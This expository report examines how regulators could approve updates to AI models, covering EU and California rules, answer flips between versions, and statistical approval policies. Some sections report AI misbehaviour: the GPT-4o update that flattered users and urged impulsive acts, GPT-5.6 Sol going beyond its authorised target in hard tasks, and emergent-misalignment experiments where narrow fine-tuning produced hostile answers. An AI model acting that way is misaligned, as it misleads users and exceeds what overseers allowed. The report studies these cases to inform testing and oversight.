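The Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy, and its underlying criterion is still a significant change in the model. It could therefore argue that someone who removed the safeguards from a very capable model using little computation had changed the model's systemic risk enough to become a provider. The FAQ weakens this argument because it describes the one-third compute threshold as the specific condition. A separate rule for removing safeguards would be clearer and would not burden the many companies that fine-tune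 models harmlessly.

The exact thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's consultation draft suggested 10²² operations as the threshold for a general-purpose model, a tenth of the final figure. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of the small models it had used as examples came from non-commercial research and were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

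As training methods improve, any fixed amount of computation becomes a less reliable guide to how much a modification changes a model. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If better methods cut the computation needed for a modification from 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations to 5 × 10²³, the modified model would differ just as much from the original, but its maker would fall below the 10²⁴ threshold.

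Kaplan also discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It reflects better methods as well as more computation, but not the reinforcement learning that follows, so on its own it would miss many of the changes that matter to product makers. Tests of the modified model on relevant tasks would be better evidence than either number.

### When developers must update their safety reports

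The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a developer of a model with systemic risk writes a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and submits it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The developer must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. Further training, new tools, a new kind of use or a serious incident could do this. If the developer deliberately makes such a change, it must finish the new risk assessment and report before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

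This is a better test of an update than counting operations, because even a change that takes little compute can require a new report. It resembles keeping a driverless car's safety case up to date. But the developer decides whether a change undermines the developer's own explanation, and the code concentrates on extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control, so a model can get worse at reading medical notes without affecting any of them.

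California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The law does not define a substantial modification, but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. According to the National Law Review, a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

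Outsiders can at least read and criticise these criteria, which they cannot do with most makers' internal rules. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But different developers can set different criteria.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 seem to fall outside this definition, so the law would not require a report when Anthropic modifies them. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and can recommend changes.

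### When the supplier changes the model

A company that builds an approved product on someone else's model has to learn of changes to the model before it can assess them. Under the Code of Practice, suppliers keep their model documentation up to date for these companies. A product maker can also request more information if it explains the need, and the supplier should normally answer within 14 days, according to Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice*. That is quick for an exchange between companies, but the product may already be running on the new model while its maker waits.

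The AI Act also requires the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. Schnurr finds that the Act contains little about how companies should notify each other of modifications, so a maker that wants advance warning has to negotiate for it.

Suppliers also test new versions on randomly selected users, sometimes for only a few days. Two doctors could put the same case to the same product on the same morning and get answers from different models. The Act has a procedure for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, but it seems to have no equivalent for general-purpose models.

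Retirement is more disruptive because the maker cannot keep the old version. Suppose the supplier gives six months' notice, the maker needs two months to test a replacement, and an authority takes five months to review it. The product would be unavailable for a month even without delays. The maker can shorten this gap if the authority has already agreed to a change plan with tests for any replacement model.

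### An improved risk score in a hospital

One of Schnurr's examples shows how a good update to one product can cause problems in others. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. Before an operation, System A estimates the patient's risk of death or major complications. System B uses that estimate to recommend anaesthetic doses. After the operation, System C monitors the patient for deterioration, with tighter alarm thresholds if System A classed the patient as high risk. System D helps the hospital allocate beds and discharge patients, partly based on System C's estimates.

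The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this change in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But Systems B and C may now receive scores outside the range for which their vendors validated them, and System C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

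The example has no figures, so suppose that System A used to overestimate the risk for many elderly patients. It classed 200 out of 1,000 patients as high risk before the update and classes 120 that way now. The other 80, all elderly, now get System C's looser thresholds. Suppose also that 6% of them, about five people, deteriorate. If the tight thresholds catch 90% of such cases and the loose ones 70%, System C will miss about one more deteriorating patient per 1,000 operations. These patients had extra protection because System A overestimated their risk, and they lost it when the vendor corrected the scores.

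System A's tests would not reveal this, since its scores are better. System C's vendor may not know about the update, and the hospital may be the only organisation that knows how the four systems connect. Before accepting the update, the hospital could run the new scores through System C on old patient records. It could also monitor the share of patients System A classes as high risk. A fall from 20% to 12% would be obvious after 1,000 patients, long before the hospital could detect one extra missed case in the outcomes.

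Schnurr uses the example to ask who should be responsible when several systems together create a risk. The vendor of System A seems the right party to warn others that its scores have shifted, but it cannot test every product that uses them. The hospital connected the systems, so it should have to test the combination, with the vendors' help. A general-purpose model makes this problem worse, because one update can affect hundreds of products whose makers don't know of one another.

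### Fixing a version by contract

A product maker can reduce these surprises by agreeing with its supplier on a fixed version of the model. Suppliers often let customers request a dated version instead of the latest one. A good contract would also set a notice period for retiring a version and a period when the old and new versions are both available, so that the maker can run them on the same cases.

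Even if the weights are fixed, a supplier can change the answers by changing a filter, a system prompt or the software that runs the model, as Anthropic did in April when it changed Claude Code's system prompt. The contract therefore has to cover these too. The maker can't take a checksum of a model that runs on the supplier's servers. It can send the same few hundred test cases every day and look for unusual changes in the answers, but this would probably miss a small decline in one group.

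Keeping an old version also has drawbacks. The maker misses improvements and perhaps safety fixes, and a small company may lack the bargaining power to get a long commitment. When the contract ends, the change from the old version to the current one may be much larger than any single update would have been.

A maker can avoid most of this by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. It can then keep the same version for as long as it likes and verify every file. However, it must also secure and maintain the model itself, and the model may be less capable than the best hosted ones.

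### The test update under three products

Suppose the supplier of a general-purpose model makes the test update, and the affected group is non-English cases, which make up 10% of the supplier's test set. The supplier sees the model's overall error rate fall from 8% to 7%, while the rate for non-English cases rises to 11%.

In the EU this is still the same model, because its own provider retrained it, and the one-third test does not apply. The supplier must update the documentation. The rise in errors would probably not require a new safety report under the Code of Practice, since mistakes in non-English cases are unlikely to undermine an argument about biological weapons. In California, if the model is a frontier model, the supplier's own criteria determine whether it must publish a transparency report. The report would have to list the model's supported languages but not its performance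 in each.

Three companies sell approved symptom checkers built on the model. If the supplier's error rates carry over to their products, the update affects them differently:

| Where doctors use the product | Cases not in English | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rural health service | 0% | 8% | 6.6% |
| A city hospital | 10% | 8% | 7.0% |
| A clinic for recent migrants | 60% | 8% | 9.2% |

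The supplier can truthfully say that the model has improved, and two of the three makers would agree. The supplier may not know which products handle so many non-English cases that they now make more errors, and the makers may not know that the supplier has retrained the model.

If the third maker's contract fixes the model version it uses, it can compare the old and new versions on stored non-English cases before switching. If it found the extra errors, it could keep the old version until the supplier retired it, and meanwhile test another supplier's model for those cases. Without such a contract, the clinic's patients would get the new version on the day the supplier released it.

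## What updates do to a model's abilities: experiments and incidents

A regulator that lets a maker update an approved system without a new review assumes that the system can still do what it did before. Researchers have tested this assumption by running successive versions of a model on the same cases. An update usually preserves average ability and often improves it, but individual answers are less stable, and behaviour that nobody tests can change within days.

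### Cases that only the old version got right

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021), an early study of the problem in image recognition, defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips.

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 93% on 1,000 cases. The maker could get this result with 30 positive flips and no negative ones. It could also get it with 70 positive flips and 40 negative ones:

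| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Here the negative flip rate is 4%. Some researchers divide by only the 900 cases the old version got right, which gives 4.4%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a third measure, the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips. That share is 40 out of 70 here, or 57%, so most of the new version's mistakes are ones the old version did not make.

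New mistakes can do more harm than old ones because people adapt to a tool. Bansal and colleagues argued in 2019 that a more accurate update can make a person and an AI system perform worse together, since the person has learned when to trust the old version. A radiologist who has found a tool reliable on small fractures for a year has little reason to start double-checking those results after an update.

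### How often answers flip

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive open-weight models on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their developers released them between December 2023 and April 2025. These are some of the results:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers that became wrong |
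|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | School mathematics | +35.6 points | 32 of 657 (4.9%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Short programs | +2.2 points | 26 of 257 (10.1%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to Mistral 0.3 | Harder mathematics | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

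Some of these flips are only changes of luck. A model that doesn't know an answer may guess right in one version and wrong in the next. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many negative flips guessing would produce. If the old version's accuracy is *a*, the new version's is *b*, and each question has *k* options, the expected share of all questions is

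(1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) ÷ (*k* − 1).

For the Qwen update on the multiple-choice test in the table, *a* is 41.5% and *b* is 43.6%. With ten options per question, guessing would produce negative flips on about 3.7% of all questions. The actual figure was 12.2%, so guessing does not explain most of the flips. On a harder science test with four options, the same update had negative flips on 13.6% of the questions. Guessing alone would produce about 14%, so this result is no evidence that the model lost any knowledge.

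Flip rates also tended to be lower where the old model was good at the task. Qwen2.5 solved about nine in ten of the school mathematics problems, and the updated model failed on few of those. Mistral 0.2 solved only a small share of the harder problems, and its successor failed on more than half of the ones it had solved. Regulators mostly approve systems for tasks they do well, so the low rates in the table are a better guide to approved products than the high ones, though even a 2.6% rate would affect many patients.

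Sheng and Lu took one answer from each version, which is a further weakness. They note that Cacioli proposed asking each version the same question repeatedly and counting only reliable changes.

### Preventing flips

Retraining a model on newer data of the same kind can make it fail on many inputs it used to get right, even if the maker keeps all the old data. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the maker goes back to the original pretrained model and fine-tunes it on the old and new data together. The new version is more accurate overall but has a high rate of these new errors, called negative flips. The paper proposes blending the weights of the two versions, which keeps the new one closer to the old.

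Other methods change the training. A maker can train the new version to imitate the old one, or combine the answers of several models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how Xie and colleagues required the new model to stay within a maximum negative flip rate, which could be zero. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a method that tries to preserve the old model's margins (how far the right answer is ahead of the alternatives), because a small margin makes even a confident answer easier to overturn. It notes that flips are most likely when a classifier has to learn new categories.

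A regulator could ask for a change plan to include a maximum flip rate alongside the usual pass marks. But a version trained to stay close to its predecessor may also keep some of its mistakes. These training methods are also of little use to a maker that buys a component from someone else. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the flips that occur when an independently trained search component replaces an old one. The maker of a product built on a general-purpose model faces much the same situation when its supplier releases a new version.

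Such a maker could keep both versions and send risky cases to the old one, if it could tell which cases were risky. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs and found that none worked for every task and update. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was a good warning sign when the researchers already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly. Without that knowledge, which a maker rarely has for live cases, confidence was only somewhat better than chance.

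They also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model in three of the updates. In one, this repaired 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but there were only 17 such flips. In another, the better of two warning signs caught 40% of that update's negative flips. Using the old model also brings back its errors, so the method helps only if it repairs more answers than it spoils.

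### Abilities that last

The same data are also good evidence that abilities persist. Across the five updates and six tests in Sheng and Lu, accuracy rose in 29 of 30 comparisons. In the one exception, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the multiple-choice test covering many subjects when Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3.

Harmon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a wider study, which used 12 public tests covering close to 100 subject areas to compare nearly 30 models before and after further training. Earlier research had often found that training a model on something new made it forget a great deal. With developers' usual training methods, Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting after correcting for guesses, and generally less in larger models. Teaching a model to follow instructions often improved its mathematics.

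But the losses were uneven. Models lost more knowledge of culture than of most other subjects, and one model specialised in mathematics forgot much of what it knew in many areas. When developers gave an instruction-following model extensive further training in reasoning, the results varied and no single factor explained them.

A model may still have some of the knowledge it seems to have forgotten. Harmon and colleagues found that a model trained further on code might answer a question about a US president and then carry on writing code, which made the answer hard to extract. Its developers could probably recover the knowledge with better prompts or a little more training, but a user who asks in the ordinary way still gets a worse answer.

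This evidence supports a presumption that average performance on a tested task will survive an ordinary update, but it is weaker support for skipping the test. Developers release the versions that do well and discard the others, so the abilities of published models have already been checked. Developers also pay close attention to well-known tests, but not to something like a symptom checker's accuracy in Portuguese.

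### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

An apparent loss of ability can also come from a badly designed test. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They gave both versions 500 prime numbers and asked whether each was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become worse.

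Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime", but neither worked out the answer. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers that were not prime, the decline disappeared, as TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reports. In a later talk about the wider study, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they saw no evidence of lost capability, but the model responded differently to certain prompts, and users needed slightly different ones to get the same results.

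They were right about the primes. Both versions would have scored about 50%, the same as guessing, on a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. A regulator that certified the March version on primes alone would have certified an ability the model never had, and the June update would only have exposed the mistake.

For certification, though, a maker that claims its model has kept an ability should have to demonstrate it with the prompts its customers will use. It is not enough that the ability survives somewhere in the model. A company whose product sends GPT-4 a fixed prompt depends on the model's answers to that prompt. If those answers get worse, so does the product, even if an expert could restore them by rewording the prompt.

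### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had made several changes at once to take better account of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*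 (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update did well in OpenAI's pre-release tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI trusted the favourable results over the expert testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

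OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

A certificate for GPT-4o's competence in mathematics and coding would probably have remained accurate throughout. But the model treated people differently, in a way that mattered most to those who were angry or distressed. The case also supports the FDA's request that makers assess the combined effect of all the changes in a plan, because OpenAI had found nothing wrong in its separate tests.

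More recent updates have both improved and worsened behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, when given difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra understood users' intentions much better. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wants. This is one blogger's judgement, based partly on other users' reports, but it suggests that an improvement in behaviour can be less durable than an improvement in ability.

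### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on emergent misalignment show that a small amount of training can change a model's behavior far outside the task it was trained on. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, then asked them questions unrelated to code. The models sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers, which the researchers called misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts the rate of misaligned answers at 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how widely the problem had spread, because the eight questions were not a neutral sample.

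Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same faulty code, but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so it depended on the apparent reason for writing the code as well as on the code itself. One explanation is that a model infers from bad examples what kind of author it is imitating, and then imitates that author everywhere.

Experiments with Qwen2.5-14B fit this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of internal activity that existed before any harmful training. When the researchers blocked it throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model that had received no harmful training, the share rose as high as 45.4%. This is strong evidence about one model, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the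 cause as contested.

Other researchers have found the effect in models of many families and sizes, including after fine-tuning that changes very few parameters. Such training would fall far below the EU's one-third compute test for a modified model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies from question to question. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured misalignment rates also change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and a single rate does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

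An attempt to repair one of these models shows how a certifier could be misled. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice and then adjusting its internal activity to make it more honest:

| | Misaligned answers | Score on an honesty test |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 56.3% |
| After training on risky advice | 40.7% | 46.2% |
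| After the first repair method | 24.2% | 79.4% |
| After the second repair method | 20.8% | 74.6% |

Judged only by the honesty test, the repaired model seemed better than the original, but more than a fifth of its answers were still misaligned.

Makers of approved products have no reason to train them on sabotaged code, so these experiments are weak evidence of how often ordinary retraining goes wrong. They are better evidence about what to test afterwards. For example, fine-tuning a medical assistant on billing records could also change its advice to patients, and a maker that tested only its billing would miss this.

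### One model, two scores

All these comparisons assume that the tester ran both versions the same way. A model's score also depends on the set-up, the software that controls what the model can remember, which tools it can use and how long it can reason. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, is an extreme example.

The organisation behind the test ran GPT-6 Astra in two set-ups, as described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These were the scores at four levels of reasoning effort:

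| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model scored 35.2% in the standard set-up with reasoning turned off, twice its score at low reasoning effort, so a tester could not assume that a little more reasoning always helps.

Mowshowitz reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in the adapted one. The update therefore raised the score in the standard set-up by about 8 points, while switching to the adapted set-up added about 30. A company could make almost any update look like a large improvement by testing the old version in the standard set-up and the new version in the adapted one.

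OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which set-up is right. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up because the software discarded the model's reasoning after each move. OpenAI argued that a test always measures the model together with the software around it. ARC Prize replied that a common set-up makes comparisons between companies fair.

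A tester should hold the set-up constant to find out whether a new model is better than an old one. A regulator approving a product needs results from the set-up that customers will use, and the certificate should describe that set-up.

### The test update, case by case

The test update reduces errors from 800 to 700 in 10,000 cases, but these totals leave the number of flips almost completely open. At one extreme, only 30 cases are newly wrong, all in the affected group. At the other, the new version corrects all 800 of the old errors and makes 700 new ones. Suppose that 3.3% of cases are newly wrong, the rate that Usama and Qadir found on non-medical questions after a medical fine-tuning. The flips might then look like this:

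| | Newly wrong | Newly right | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affected group (1,000 cases) | 45 | 15 | +30 |
| Everyone else (9,000 cases) | 285 | 415 | −130 |
| All | 330 | 430 | −100 |

An expert could read all 330 newly wrong cases in a few days. If the affected group were patients over eighty, the expert might not notice anything unusual, because they would account for 14% of these cases and 10% of all patients. But they would account for only 3.5% of the newly right cases. A maker that sorted both lists by age would see that the update created three new errors for every one it corrected among patients over eighty, while it corrected more errors than it created among everyone else.

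## Approving a long series of updates: the statistics

A maker that retrains its product every three months will release forty versions in ten years. Even if every version passes a sound test, the product can get worse, because the small losses that each test allows can add up. A bad version will also sometimes pass by luck. Statisticians have studied both problems, mostly for medical software, and some of their remedies are specific enough to write into rules.

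### What a non-inferiority test shows

In a non-inferiority test, a new version passes if the data rule out, at a set confidence level, that it is worse than a reference version by more than a set margin. The maker has the burden of proof, so a version fails if the test is too small to rule this out.

A more lenient rule is to approve any version that is not significantly worse. Suppose a maker tries the test update and the version it replaces on separate sets of 100 patients from the affected group, where the update has raised the true error rate from 8% to 11%. The measured rise is significant only if it exceeds about seven points, so the update passes about 82% of the time. It would pass a non-inferiority test with a one-point margin about 2% of the time. But with so few patients, more than nine in ten versions exactly as good as the old one would also fail that test.

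In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an update that affected 32 groups, with 512 test cases in each. One group's score had fallen slightly further than the margin allowed. The lenient rule released the update in 99.7% of trials, while the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. China's rule for retrained medical devices resembles the lenient one. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a maker needs a new submission only after a significant change in performance.

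### How permitted losses add up

If each update is compared with the latest approved version, which is the obvious reference, the permitted losses add up. This happened in the example of the hiring tool, whose plan allowed another point of error at each retraining. With a one-point margin, performance can fall by up to ten points over ten approvals, even if every decision is correct.

If one trial finds drug B non-inferior to drug A, and another finds drug C non-inferior to drug B, small losses can go unnoticed from one drug to the next. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress* explains how it could happen with migraine drugs and recommends basing the non-inferiority margin at least partly on the reference drug's original trials against a placebo.

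Clearances of American medical devices can drift similarly, because each device needs only to be substantially equivalent to an earlier one. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces a test cleared in 2008, which identifies where a tumour began, to a 2005 program for diagnosing autoimmune disease, and from there to a 1995 kit for detecting illegal drugs.

### A simulated regulator

In *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) simulated a regulator that approves updates to a diagnostic tool automatically. In each round, a company proposes a new version, which may be better or worse. The regulator tests it on data collected after the proposal, so the company cannot have trained the new version on that data. Doctors use the latest approved version.

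A new version is acceptable if it is at most five points worse than the reference on both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears), and better on at least one of them. Feng and colleagues compared six policies. Under the simplest two, the regulator approves either every update or none. Under another two, it tests each version against either the latest approved version or the original, with a 5% error rate per test and no limit on errors over the whole series.

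The other two policies, aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR, do limit errors over time. Both require a new version to be acceptable compared with every version already approved, and count any approval that breaks this rule as bad. aACP-BAC keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds at or below 0.2. Each test uses part of an error budget, and that part becomes available again once the test is more than 15 rounds old. aACP-BABR divides the expected number of bad approvals by one plus the expected number of proven improvements, and keeps this ratio at or below 0.2. A company that keeps producing clearly better versions therefore gets a larger error budget.

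The researchers ran each scenario 50 times. These sensitivity figures come from the preprint, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019):

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse (final version) | Proposals rise and fall in quality (final version) | Retraining on more and more data (average over time) | Large improvements (average over time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
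| Approve everything | Ends up useless | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| aACP-BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

In the first scenario, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and over 200 rounds the company alternated which measure got worse. When the regulator compared each version only with the latest approved one, it accepted about nine updates, and performance fell seven points on both measures. Under aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR, it accepted about one update, and performance fell about one point.

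Comparing only with the original version failed in the second scenario, where the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. Once the tool was much better than the original, the regulator had no grounds to reject versions that lost most of the gains. A fixed reference therefore protects patients against a tool that falls below its first approved standard, but not against one that loses later improvements.

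The last two columns show the downside of the safer policies. When the company retrained on more and more data, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of 95% or 96%, but some took longer to get there. The tool in use had an average sensitivity of 82.5% under the safer policies, 84.0% when the regulator compared only with the latest version, and 92.2% when it approved everything. Testing of any kind caused most of the delay. In the final scenario, where each proposal was four points better than the current version, average sensitivity was 1.4 to 1.8 points lower under the safer policies than when the regulator compared only with the latest version. According to the article's text, the final versions under aACP-BABR and that simpler policy differed by 4%, but the preprint's table lists both at about 80%.

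Feng and colleagues designed the first scenario to produce bio-creep, so it shows that bio-creep can occur but not how often real makers would cause it. The error limits also assume that the patient population stays much the same. When the researchers made the ranking of old and new versions repeatedly reverse, aACP-BAC averaged a sensitivity of 68.7%, worse than the 71.2% from never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the harder problem of approving updates while the population changes.

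Feng and colleagues concluded that no policy of this kind can limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggested that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Bad versions that pass by luck

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* that if each of *G* bad updates has a chance *η* of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *η*)^*G*. For 20 bad updates, each with a 5% chance of passing, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

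Makers add to the problem when they try many candidates and submit the one with the best score, because that score is often partly luck. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) rechecked such updates on data that had not been used to choose them. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates that had seemed better were not, depending on the collection of datasets. In 12 clinical tasks the figure was 20%. Small gains were the least reliable. When the apparent gain was half a point or less, 38% to 64% of the updates brought no real improvement, compared with at most 4% when it was above two points.

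Reusing the same test data makes matters worse, because each result helps the developer fit the next version to those cases. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who made 50 changes to a model that was already as good as possible and tested them all on the same 100 cases. When each test had its own 10% error rate, the developer got at least one worse version approved in 75% of runs. By the end, the model's AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 in the tests but had fallen by 0.025 on average.

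They propose telling the developer only whether each version passed, and dividing one error budget among all the tests that could follow from those answers. With 15 updates there are 32,767 possible tests, so equal shares are tiny. In a simulation with mostly good updates, equal shares produced an average of only two approvals. A method that reused the budget from successful tests and accounted for how similar the versions were produced an average of 5.5. Four of the authors work at the FDA, which began a research project on safe change protocols with the University of California San Francisco in December 2020, according to the FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*.

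Testing on fresh data is a simpler protection. Sun and colleagues describe the extreme case of a model that gives the right answer on every stored test case and the wrong one on everything else. They test each new version on newly simulated data and give update number *r* a share of the error budget equal to 6 ÷ (π²*r*²). If the total is 5%, the first update gets about 3%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many updates follow.

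They tried this on two AI agents that carry out statistical analyses and should raise a false positive at most 5% of the time. The checks kept the false positive rates at or below 4.5%, compared with rates that reached 9.8% and 18.3% without them. The agents also kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that an ideal choice of updates would have given. A computer can generate unlimited test data for such agents, but the maker of a diagnostic tool has to wait for data from real patients.

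### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with a one-sided 5% error rate. If each version has its own test set, the number of cases needed for each is about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. For the test update's rise from 8% to 11%, *n* is about 1,180 cases from the affected group. Because the group makes up a tenth of all cases, a random sample would need about 11,800 cases per version. A maker needs far fewer if it can recruit patients over eighty directly.

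Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number, because a case that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other and so adds little noise to the comparison. If *d* is the share of cases that exactly one version gets wrong, the formula becomes

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*d* − (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Suppose that 4.5% of the group's cases are newly wrong and 1.5% are newly right, so *d* is 6%. Testing both versions on the same cases then requires about 410 cases from the group, or 4,100 overall.

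A non-inferiority test with a three-point margin needs about the same number to pass an equally good version 80% of the time. A narrower margin or a stricter error rate needs more:

| Margin | Cases from the group, 5% error rate | Cases from the group, 0.6% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three points | 410 | 740 |
| One point | 3,700 | 6,700 |

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the number of expert answers needed by having experts judge only the cases where the two versions disagree, since cases where they agree don't affect the difference in accuracy. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, that would be about 25 of the 410 cases. In tests on real pairs of models, the method needed a median of 327 expert answers, compared with 2,906 when experts judged every sampled case. If the versions disagree on fewer cases than the margin allows, the update can pass without any expert answers.

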